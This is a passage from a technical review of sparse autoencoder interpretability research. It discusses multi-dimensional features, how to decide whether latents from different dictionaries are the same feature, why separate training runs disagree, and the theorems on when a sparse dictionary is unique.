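A SASA group is still not a reliable sign of an indivisible feature. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a separate region of its six-dimensional space. These seem to be several features that share a group, much as "blue" and "square" can share a latent. The penalty on unused dimensions is also too weak to recover a feature's true dimension. In a synthetic test, it reduced the groups for one-dimensional features from about seven effective dimensions to four.

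Block-sparse featurizers apply the same principle to vision models. *Structuring Sparsity*, by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), models an activation as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional regions, and measures sparsity by the number of active blocks of latents instead of the number of active latents. This removes the incentive to divide a circle, but creates an incentive to merge features. Two features that usually occur together activate two blocks if they are separate, but only one if they share a block with enough dimensions for both. Jerpelea (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that both splitting and composition still occur to some extent, and that a different rule for choosing the active blocks reduced splitting significantly. Jerpelea also proposes blocks of different sizes, since features can differ in their number of dimensions, but this requires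 a way to choose each size.

### Can one-dimensional features form a circle?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend one-dimensional atomic features and argue that none of this requires features with several dimensions. If one-dimensional features tend to be active together, their sums can form a manifold even when their directions are unrelated. They found small sets of SAE latents that reproduce the manifolds for dates and for hex colours, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The colour latents also responded to the same colours in ordinary text and in images.

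One-dimensional features can together produce a circle. Suppose a network has one such feature for each month, with perpendicular directions. Each feature has the value 1 on its own month and 0.5 on the months on either side, perhaps because writing about April has something in common with writing about March and May. The dot product of two different months' activation vectors is then 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for months two apart and 0 for the rest. Because the dot product depends only on how far apart the months are, they lie on a perfect circle, in calendar order, in the plane of the two directions of greatest variation. This plane contains about half of the variance.

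Engels and colleagues computed their indices on two-dimensional projections, so the indices would not show that the months are a reducible mixture. In the plane, the twelve months have a mixture index of 0.25, almost as low as that of an evenly filled circle. In the full space, the April feature is zero for nine of the twelve months, so the index is at least 0.75, which indicates a reducible mixture.

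The interventions by Engels and colleagues are harder to explain if the months are twelve separate features. Half of the information about the months would then lie outside the plane, yet the researchers still controlled the answer after replacing everything outside it with an average. This favours treating the plane as the unit for calendar arithmetic. It isn't decisive, because later layers could read a position on the circle from twelve separate features, and other tasks might use the information that the intervention erased.

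Larger dictionaries would give better evidence, because the two views predict opposite results. If a circle is one feature, more latents will divide it into shorter arcs, and the cosine similarity of neighbouring latents will rise, from 0.62 with seven latents to 0.87 with twelve and 0.97 with 24. If the circle comes from separate features with unrelated directions, the number of latents should level off and their similarity should fall towards zero. Peng and colleagues found that similarity fell almost to zero among latents for the first letters of words, but letters are discrete, and the test requires a feature that varies continuously, such as temperature or the time of day.

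Researchers could also remove a single direction. If the days of the week lie in one plane, erasing Monday's direction should greatly change Thursday's representation, because Thursday is nearly opposite Monday on the circle and has a component of −0.90 along that direction. If each day has its own perpendicular direction, the same edit should affect Monday, and perhaps Sunday and Tuesday, but leave Thursday unchanged.

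## When are two learned features the same feature?

To find out whether a feature survives, splits or disappears as a dictionary grows, researchers have to recognise it in both the smaller and the larger dictionary. They can't match latents by their position in the list because, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, shuffling an SAE's latents rearranges its weights without changing its features. Researchers therefore compare latents by one of five properties, each of which leaves something out.

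| Property compared | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|
| Decoder direction | Which inputs the latent fires on, and how later layers use the direction |
| Encoder direction | What the latent adds to the reconstruction, and the offsets and competition that help decide when it fires |
| Activations on the same text | The latent's direction, and any text outside the sample |
| Written explanation | Exceptions that the description misses |
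| Effect on the model's output | Any likeness between latents that fire on different inputs |

### How well the measures agree

In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared, decoder and activation similarity mostly agreed for feature pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The two features in one pair with a cosine of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs and made similar next words more likely.

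This is reassuring about close pairs, but the doubtful pairs matter more. Leask and colleagues' threshold for Gemma was 0.4, which is below the range they checked and applies to a different model. The choice of measure can also change the results noticeably. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* measures the share of latents in a dictionary of 4,096 that have a match in all five larger dictionaries. For SAEs trained on Gemini text embeddings, the share is 72.6 per cent by decoder direction and 59.7 per cent by activation correlation. The figures are closer for a second embedding model, Nemotron, at 69.4 and 66.4 per cent.

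A latent's encoder and decoder directions usually match it to the same counterpart in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained from different random starting weights on the same layer of a small Pythia model. When the two directions gave a latent different counterparts, both similarities were usually low. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a similar pattern when matching Gemma Scope latents with those of a domain-specific SAE, with a smaller group of latents whose two counterparts differed. But a shared counterpart is weak evidence by itself that two latents are the same feature. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, note that both directions can give the same counterpart even when its cosine similarity is only moderate, because it only has to be the most similar latent available.

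Activation measures differ in how they treat inputs on which a latent does not fire. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps inputs on which only one latent fires, because the two latents really do differ there. Without these inputs, a latent with hidden exceptions could look identical to one without any. Measures also differ in whether they subtract each latent's average activation, as Pearson correlation does. If two independent latents each fire at strength 1 on half of all tokens, their Pearson correlation is 0, but the same measure without subtraction gives 0.5. If they each fire on only 1 per cent of tokens, it gives 0.01, so subtraction matters mainly for latents that fire often.

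Written explanations are the easiest to compare and the least precise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested the descriptions on 100 sequences where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. For two latents with a similarity of 0.75, both descriptions were about percentage signs. For two with a similarity of 0.44, one was about abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations and the other about punctuation marks. They selected these examples by how well the descriptions scored, so they may not be typical. Explanations can also mislead. "Arabic script" describes two of Bricken and colleagues' latents, although one fires in exactly the places the other misses.

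### When direction and firing come apart

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, two latents could have the same decoder direction while one fires only in the first half of each document and the other only in the second half. Their decoder similarity would be 1 and their activation similarity would be 0. If two perpendicular features always occurred together at equal strength, the latents for them would have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

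Hierarchies of features produce a less extreme version of this problem. Let a parent feature have direction aₚ and value zₚ, and let a child feature, which occurs only with the parent, have direction a_c and value z_c. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses an identity that Chanin and colleagues had studied as a source of absorption:

zₚaₚ + z_c a_c = (zₚ + λz_c)aₚ + z_c(a_c − λaₚ)

On the right-hand side, the child's direction has changed to a_c − λaₚ, and the parent's activation has changed to compensate. Suppose λ = 2 and both features have the value 1. The parent's latent now fires at 3, and the reconstruction is 3aₚ + (a_c − 2aₚ) = aₚ + a_c, as before. For any λ of zero or more, both latents fire on exactly the same inputs as the originals. But if aₚ and a_c are perpendicular and have length one, the cosine similarity between the child's new and old directions is

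1/√(1 + λ²)

which is 0.45 at λ = 2. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore treat the new latent as a different feature.

Negative values of λ produce absorption, which is complete at λ = −1. With the frequencies from the earlier absorption example, the three versions compare as follows:

| λ | Child's cosine with its original direction | Inputs on which the parent's latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 1 | 25% |
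| 2 | 0.45 | 25% |
| −1 (full absorption) | 0.71 | 20% |

Comparing decoder directions gives absorption a pass at the 0.7 threshold but fails the version that fires exactly like the original. The parent's decoder direction is the same in all three versions, so comparing it can't show that the parent's latent has stopped firing on a fifth of its cases. Activation correlation works better here, though not perfectly. At λ = 2, the parent's latent fires three times as strongly when the child is present, which lowers its correlation with the original to 0.83 even though the inputs haven't changed.

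Training doesn't always determine the value of λ. The versions with λ = 0 and λ = 2 have the same reconstruction and the same L0, so a TopK SAE has the same training loss for both. An L1 penalty favors negative values of λ, which lead towards absorption.

### Comparing effects on the output

To compare two latents' effects, researchers can subtract each latent's contribution from the activation vector separately and record how the model's output changes. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the cosine between the two sets of changes over many inputs. If the rest of the model were linear, causal similarity would equal the latents' activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them.

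The second number can be high even if the decoder directions are perpendicular. For example, if the later layers use only the sum of two coordinates, adding 1 to either has the same effect. Causal similarity can't exceed the first number, so it is zero for two latents that never fire on the same input, whatever they do to the output. By this measure, Chanin and colleagues' latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L" would be completely different, even if both made the model answer "L". To treat them as the same, a researcher would have to compare their typical effects, whether or not those effects occur on the same inputs.

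Later layers aren't linear in practice. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a similar upper bound for non-linear layers, which gives more weight to inputs where the output is more sensitive. But the bound uses a linear approximation that is accurate only if removing a latent changes the activation vector very little.

### Matching whole dictionaries

Comparing whole dictionaries also requires a rule for pairing their latents. Three rules are common:

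- **Nearest neighbour** pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can have the same partner.
- **One-to-one matching** gives each latent a different partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.
- **Exclusive matching** links every pair whose similarity passes a threshold, then keeps a link only if neither latent has any other link.

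These rules can give three different answers for dictionaries of three latents. In the first dictionary, a₁ and a₂ lie in a plane at angles of 20 and −25 degrees. In the second, b₁ and b₂ lie in the same plane at 0 and 70 degrees. The remaining latents, a₃ and b₃, both point straight out of the plane. The cosine similarities are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0 |
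| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and all three latents in the first dictionary have a match above 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm can use b₁ only once. It pairs a₂ with b₁ and a₁ with b₂, because that gives a total of 2.55, while pairing a₁ with b₁ gives 1.85. Only two of its pairs pass the threshold. Exclusive matching keeps only the pair a₃ and b₃, because b₁ has two links.

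If a₁ and a₂ are fragments of b₁, nearest-neighbour matching correctly links both to it, but this doesn't mean that the second dictionary contains three separate counterparts. *SharedSAE* therefore treats nearest-neighbour similarity as an upper bound on the similarity that any one-to-one matching could achieve.

The matching rules seem to give more similar results in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours, and that the fraction above their threshold was essentially the same under either rule. For SAEs trained on different collections of text, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that 26 to 59 per cent of directions match one-to-one and 25 to 57 per cent match exclusively.

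Feature splitting is hard to capture with any of these rules because a broad latent only partly matches each of the narrower latents it splits into. Suppose a latent splits into four with the same direction, each active on a different share of its inputs and accounting for a quarter of its total squared activation. Each has an activation similarity of √0.25 = 0.5 with the original, so none passes a threshold of 0.7, although together they replace the original exactly.

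Suvorikova and colleagues address this by allowing a latent to match several others. They give each latent a weight proportional to its average squared activation, then use optimal transport to move the weights of one dictionary onto the other. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving weight the shortest total distance, and here similar latents count as closer together. In the example above, a quarter of the original's weight goes to each of the four new latents. In the earlier example of absorption, 20 per cent of the parent's weight goes to the latent that has absorbed it. These results are exact only when the method considers those latents alone, because in a full dictionary some of the weight may go to other latents. The method also replaces a yes-or-no answer with fractions that depend on the similarity measure, the text and a smoothing setting.

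### Why a threshold can't define identity

Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Similarity above a threshold isn't. Suppose three SAEs each contain a latent whose direction lies in the same plane, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The first and second have a cosine similarity of 0.77, as do the second and third, so both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. The first and third have a cosine similarity of only 0.17, so they fail. If passing the threshold were the test for being the same feature, the second latent would be the same feature as both the first and the third, even though those two would be different features.

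A stricter threshold only makes the chain longer. Guaranteeing a cosine similarity of 0.7 after two steps requires at least 0.92 at each step, and a longer chain requires an even higher value. Real dictionaries may contain such chains. If 24 latents are spread evenly around a circular feature, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but latents twelve steps apart point in opposite directions.

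Researchers could put all linked latents into one group, as Leask and colleagues do when they swap latents between SAEs. Being in the same group is then transitive, but a group may contain latents that are nothing like each other. Researchers could instead require every pair in a group to pass the threshold, but the group as a whole may still have nothing in common. *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, by the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), illustrates this problem with three discs. One is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and the third half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three discs.

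Three latents can all be similar to each other without there being a feature that all three represent. Suppose red, blue and yellow have perpendicular directions, and one latent adds red and blue equally, another blue and yellow, and the third red and yellow. Every pair of latents then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used for Gemma.

### Similar in what respect?

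Goodman argues more broadly that calling two things similar has no definite meaning until someone names the respect in which they are similar. Any two things are alike in some way. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if every class of things is a property, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. In a world of three things, for example, any two share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. People therefore have to decide which properties matter, and this depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in counter, a pilot cares about weight and a passenger about destination, so they would disagree about which suitcases are alike.

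A second difficulty is that the word "similar" adds nothing once we name the respect in which two things are similar. Saying that two suitcases are similar in having the same destination is just saying that they have the same destination.

Stating how similarity is measured resolves the first objection. The claim that two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.77 is exact, and anyone with the two SAEs can check it. But the second objection still applies, because calling the two features the same adds no information unless there is a reason to care about decoder directions in particular.

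A purpose can supply that reason. Someone who monitors text for the child feature could use either the original latent or the version with λ = 2, since both fire on the same inputs. But the choice matters to someone who edits the model by adding the child's direction to its activations. The second version's direction is a_c − 2aₚ, so adding it would also suppress the parent feature. Beyond such uses, it isn't clear what fact would settle whether the two latents are really the same. Judging sameness by purpose works for someone with a particular task, but it doesn't give a single count of the features in a model.

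People who believe in atomic features have a stronger reply, which Goodman's own examples suggest. Two performances of a symphony can sound very different and still be performances of the same work, because both follow the score. Similarly, if a network has a fixed set of features, two latents are the same when they recover the same member of that set, and cosine similarity is only evidence that they do. A similarity threshold would then work like the tolerance on a measuring instrument, and its failure to be transitive would be inconvenient but not contradictory. But this reply requires independent grounds for believing that the set exists. Without them, saying that two latents are the same because they represent the same feature is no more informative than saying, in Goodman's example, that all letter *a*s are alike in being *a*s.

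### Latents as sets of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, set directions aside and treat each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. A human concept is also a set of inputs, such as all words that start with "s". This gives definitions that don't mention cosine similarity:

- **Splitting** occurs when a broad latent's set is approximately the union of several narrower sets that hardly overlap.
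- **Hierarchy** means that one set lies inside another.
- **Absorption** occurs when some inputs that belong to a child concept are missing from the parent latent's set.

On this view, two latents are the same if they fire on the same inputs. This makes sameness transitive, because it is equality between sets of inputs, and the parent and child latents with λ = 2 count as the same as the originals. Small errors are also easier to control. If one latent disagrees with a second on 1 per cent of inputs, and the second with a third on 1 per cent, the first and third disagree on at most 2 per cent. However, the percentage has to be adjusted for how often the latents fire, because two latents that each fire on 0.1 per cent of inputs, and never together, disagree on only 0.2 per cent of inputs.

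Sets also leave out how strongly a latent fires, so a latent that fires weakly for cold weather and strongly for hot weather would count as the same feature as one that does the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SAEs preserve the nesting of human concepts, such as words starting with "st" within words starting with "s". They used 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and the first-letter task. For each prefix, they took the latents that fired on at least 70 per cent of the prefix's tokens and chose the one that fired on the smallest set of tokens. Only 5 per cent of these sets roughly matched the letter they were chosen for. The set for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox". A written rule for this set scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a rule can score well on held-out tokens and still describe the wrong set.

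Of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes, only 0.8 per cent had latent sets nested in the same way. In 39 per cent of pairs, the two prefixes merged into one set, and in 29 per cent neither set was nested as it should have been. Words starting with "tw", for instance, ended up under "w" instead of "t". The mismatch is large, although the exact figures depend on the 70 per cent cut-off and spelling may be unusually difficult.

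The same experiments suggest that the definition of absorption is too broad, because it counts every child input that the parent latent misses. Across the SAEs, the usual absorption rate had a correlation of 0.15 with the rate of all misses, but 0.95 with the rate of misses where another latent fired instead. The definition therefore needs a second condition, that another latent fires on the missed inputs. That latent rarely fires only on inputs with the parent feature. In one TopK SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s". A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding".

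The definition of splitting is also very permissive. Dividing the set for punctuation into commas, full stops and question marks would satisfy it, but so would dividing it into punctuation from the first and second halves of documents. Any set with more than one input can be divided, so only sets with a single input can't split, as in the lookup table with one latent for every activation vector.

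## Do separate training runs find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the random seed. Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds learn from the same activations with the same loss and dictionary size. If the activations have a unique decomposition and SAEs find it, the two dictionaries should contain the same latents in a different order. Comparing them therefore tests uniqueness, one of the three properties of canonical units, and doesn't require knowing the model's features.

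If two training runs produce different dictionaries, at least one isn't the model's own set of features. That set could still exist, because SAEs might be bad at finding it. Agreement between runs is only limited evidence that they found it, because runs with the same loss have the same biases. For example, an L1 penalty rewards absorption whatever the seed, so both runs could learn the same flawed latents. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returns the same directions every time (unless two of them have equal variance), but people find these directions harder to interpret than SAE latents.

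### Shared latents and orphans

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42 per cent of latents were shared. They called the rest orphans, and most of these were very different from their counterparts.

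They then trained seven more SAEs. About 35 per cent of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. This proportion fell slowly with each added run and seemed to be levelling off well above zero, so training more SAEs may never produce a match for every latent. In their largest test, with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 per cent of their latents.

Agreement fell when the dictionary was wider or more latents were active per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. These differences help explain why Leask and colleagues matched 94 per cent of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, since their SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. The pattern also suggests that absorption isn't the main cause of disagreement, because absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and longer training,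 while agreement improves with both.

Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many orphans had good explanations. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and fired on fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that people would recognise.

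### How much do the orphans matter?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs, fired less often than the stable ones. Removing them damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. They also tended to respond to surface details of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

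This is reassuring for most of the dictionary, but not for the latents that most affect the model's predictions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

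They traced this to a few extremely large activation values, which make a single direction account for most of the variance (97 per cent in GPT-2). If this direction is v, an SAE can reconstruct 2v using either one latent along v with an activation of 2, or two latents along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, where u is any direction perpendicular to v. When the two latents have activations of 1.41 each, the u parts cancel and the sum is 2v. A TopK SAE with room for both latents has the same loss either way, so each run can learn a different u. If the u directions from two runs are perpendicular, their latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and count as different.

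An L1 penalty breaks the tie by favouring the case where the activations sum to 2 over the one where they sum to 2.83. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the proportion of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. But the latents that cause the problem make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training left agreement across whole dictionaries at 44 to 68 per cent, so most orphans need another explanation.

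### The case for expecting agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have accepted disagreement between runs too readily. They want every SAE study to report a consistency score, because interpretations of latents that don't reappear in another run can't add to shared knowledge. Their score pairs the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M scored 0.80.

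This result conflicts less than it seems with the 42 per cent reported by Paulo and Belrose, because an average similarity isn't a proportion of shared latents. About 17 per cent of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Pairs with higher similarity scores did have more similar meanings. A language model rated the likeness of their explanations at 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

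The two teams disagree about which SAE designs are most consistent across training runs. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were less so. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs hardly ever fired, which lowered their average consistency, so the ranking may depend on training settings as much as on the design.

Their theoretical argument rests on the spark condition, under which no two different codes with at most k active latents give the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries both meet it and reconstruct enough varied data exactly, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their latents. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes SAEs towards meeting these requirements. But real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem assumes an enormous number of examples. That number is k times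 the square of the number of ways to choose k latents, which is 940,800 for 16 latents with three active and has about 200 digits for 16,384 latents with 32 active. SAEs may need far fewer examples in practice, since the 16-latent version recovered the true directions almost perfectly from 50,000, but the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer.

### Restricting what an SAE can learn

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) developed archetypal SAEs for image models in *Archetypal SAE*. Each decoder direction in these SAEs has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would be impractical, so the researchers first summarise the data as 32,000 cluster centres and learn only the weights. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages.

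On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for TopK. Both explained 89 per cent of the variance. The relaxed version was also better at assigning separate latents to objects in synthetic collages. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, also scored 0.93 for similarity but explained only 55 per cent of the variance, so high agreement alone is less impressive.

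The improvement may have a simpler explanation, which is that the runs start with the same dictionary. In the published pseudocode, each latent starts at the cluster centre with the same number, so runs that use the same centres have identical starting dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) cites a concurrent study by the same researchers that attributes the gain in agreement to this shared start, not to the restriction. The dispute also matters for public SAEs, because Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

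*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka design by treating every latent as its own group, so that the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on must each reconstruct the activations as well as possible. Two of these ordered SAEs that started from the same weights but trained on different collections of text had dictionaries with a similarity of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the latents late in the order had barely moved from their starting values. If so, some of the similarity comes from the shared starting weights and is not evidence that the SAEs found the same features in the language model.

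Across different seeds on Gemma-2-2B, the earliest of an ordered SAE's 4,096 latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average stability over all latents was lower. Wang and colleagues also prove that the best ordered SAE recovers the true features in order from most to least common. But the proof assumes the spark condition, which already makes the features unique. The ordering only fixes their positions in the list and gives no basis for choosing between two different decompositions that are equally good.

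### When are the codes unique too?

Two training runs could learn the same dictionary and still describe an input with different latents. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore define an SAE design as nearly identifiable if any two runs on unlimited data give almost the same decoder directions and almost the same activations on every input, up to the order and sign of the latents. The definition doesn't mention true features, so researchers can test it on real models.

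Their first theorem is that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. The proof uses a dictionary in which two pairs of directions span the same plane, such as

(1, 0) and (0, 1)

(0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8)

The vector (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the sum of the first pair of directions, and also the sum of the second pair. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so one encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist. The proof uses a contrived dictionary whose directions all lie in a k-dimensional space, so it doesn't show that trained SAEs have this problem.

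To rule the problem out, Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property, which requires every small set of directions to be nearly perpendicular. For a code z, the reconstruction Dz must have nearly the same length as the code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where a smaller δ means a better-behaved dictionary. For the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction is (0.2, −0.2), with a squared length of 0.08. The smallest δ that allows this is 0.96, so the pair does very badly.

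Checking every set of latents in a large dictionary is impossible, so the approximate version of the condition covers only sets formed by combining the latents active on one input in the data with those active on another. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct well, and their latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof by computer, found that their original assumption about variety was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

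The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, makes two changes to a TopK SAE. It allows negative activations, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. It also adds a penalty that discourages overlap among directions that are likely to be active together. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table compares them on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per input. AbsTopK allows negative activations but has no penalty. The table's overlap is the number of active latents two runs share, divided by the number active in either.

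| Design | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active latents | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The TopK result supports measuring codes separately from dictionaries. The TopK dictionaries look fairly similar, but an overlap of 0.40 means that only about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input correspond between runs. For iSAE, about 28 do.

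Allowing negative activations accounts for all of this gain. Adding the penalty then reduced the overlap on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2, from 0.52 to 0.59. Neither iSAE version beat TopK on both reconstruction and overlap for either model. On synthetic data, iSAE-ME reached an overlap of 0.997 with almost no error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of training with real activations. Real activations may also, unlike the synthetic ones, not be sparse sums of a fixed list of directions.

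### Why do runs disagree?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The benefit of longer training fits this explanation, as does an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. They pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, so a dictionary doesn't need many orphans to perform well. But further training moved some of its latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that some orphans help reduce the loss and aren't just leftovers from poor training.

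A shortage of examples explains some of the disagreement about rare features. In the SAEs of Song and colleagues, matched latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, or about 1,200 times over the 500 million training tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most frequent had 0.96. But latents that fired between 27,000 and 600,000 times during training averaged only 0.84, and they probably had enough data. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, so they weren't rare either.

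Runs might also divide the same feature manifold in different places. This can't explain many orphans if the manifolds are circles. Suppose two runs each cover a circle with seven evenly spaced latents, and one set is rotated as far as possible from the other. Each latent is still within 26 degrees of a latent in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.90, so all seven count as shared. Matches can be worse for features with more dimensions. If two runs learn unrelated sets of perpendicular axes for a 16-dimensional feature, the best match for an axis typically has a similarity of only about 0.5.

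Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but the space they spanned was much the same in every run, and synthetic features confined to a few dimensions behaved the same way. For GPT-2, however, that space had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. Two runs could share a space that large without sharing any particular multi-dimensional feature.

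The remaining possibility is that the activations have no unique sparse decomposition. The two ways of writing 2v show that the TopK loss doesn't determine a unique one for the dominant direction in GPT-2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating SAE features in general as one valid approximate decomposition among several. An added rule can always select one of them, as the L1 penalty did. But that penalty also encourages absorption, so separate runs may find the same decomposition because of the penalty and not because the model uses that decomposition.

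### Could agreement set the dictionary size?

Simulations by Song and colleagues suggest a possible stopping rule: train several SAEs at each size and stop at the size where they agree most. When an SAE had as many latents as there were true features, separate runs agreed almost perfectly. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAE still had latents that closely matched the true features (0.95 on average), but similarity between runs fell to 0.77 because the surplus latents varied. With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity between runs was 0.60.

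Paulo and Belrose saw no such peak in Pythia, where agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Their wider SAEs had fewer training tokens per latent, which probably accounts for part of the fall. The simulations give another reason why a real model might have no peak. Some features are far more common than others, and these take up a disproportionate share of an SAE's latents. In the simulation, a group of features that occurred twice as often as another got about 2.6 times as many latents. A dictionary can therefore have both too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, and making it larger fixes the shortage but worsens the excess.

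## Could there be one set of atomic features?

Disagreement between training runs doesn't rule out a fixed set of features. Mathematicians have studied an idealized version of the problem, in which every activation vector is exactly a sparse sum of directions from an unknown dictionary. They ask whether a different dictionary could produce the same vectors.

### When the data allow only one dictionary

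In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved a uniqueness theorem like the one Song and colleagues use. If the true dictionary and the learned one both meet the spark condition, only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity fits a large and varied enough set of examples. Hillar and Sommer proved that only the true dictionary has to meet the condition in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011).

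The argument is simplest when each vector uses two directions. All the examples that use directions a₁ and a₂ lie in one plane. Suppose a second dictionary also builds each example from two of its own directions. It has a limited number of pairs, so with enough examples, two vectors that point in different directions must use the same pair. That pair therefore spans the same plane. The same argument applies to the plane of a₁ and a₃, which meets the first plane in a line along a₁. If the second dictionary meets the spark condition, the planes spanned by its two pairs can meet in a line only if the pairs share a direction, so it also has a direction along a₁. Hillar and Sommer needed a longer counting argument to avoid assuming that the second dictionary meets the spark condition.

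The last section's figure of 940,800 examples, for 16 directions with three active, applies to a single set of codes that works for every possible dictionary. For any given dictionary, 2,240 randomly drawn codes, four for each set of three directions, are enough with probability one. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends such guarantees to noisy signals.

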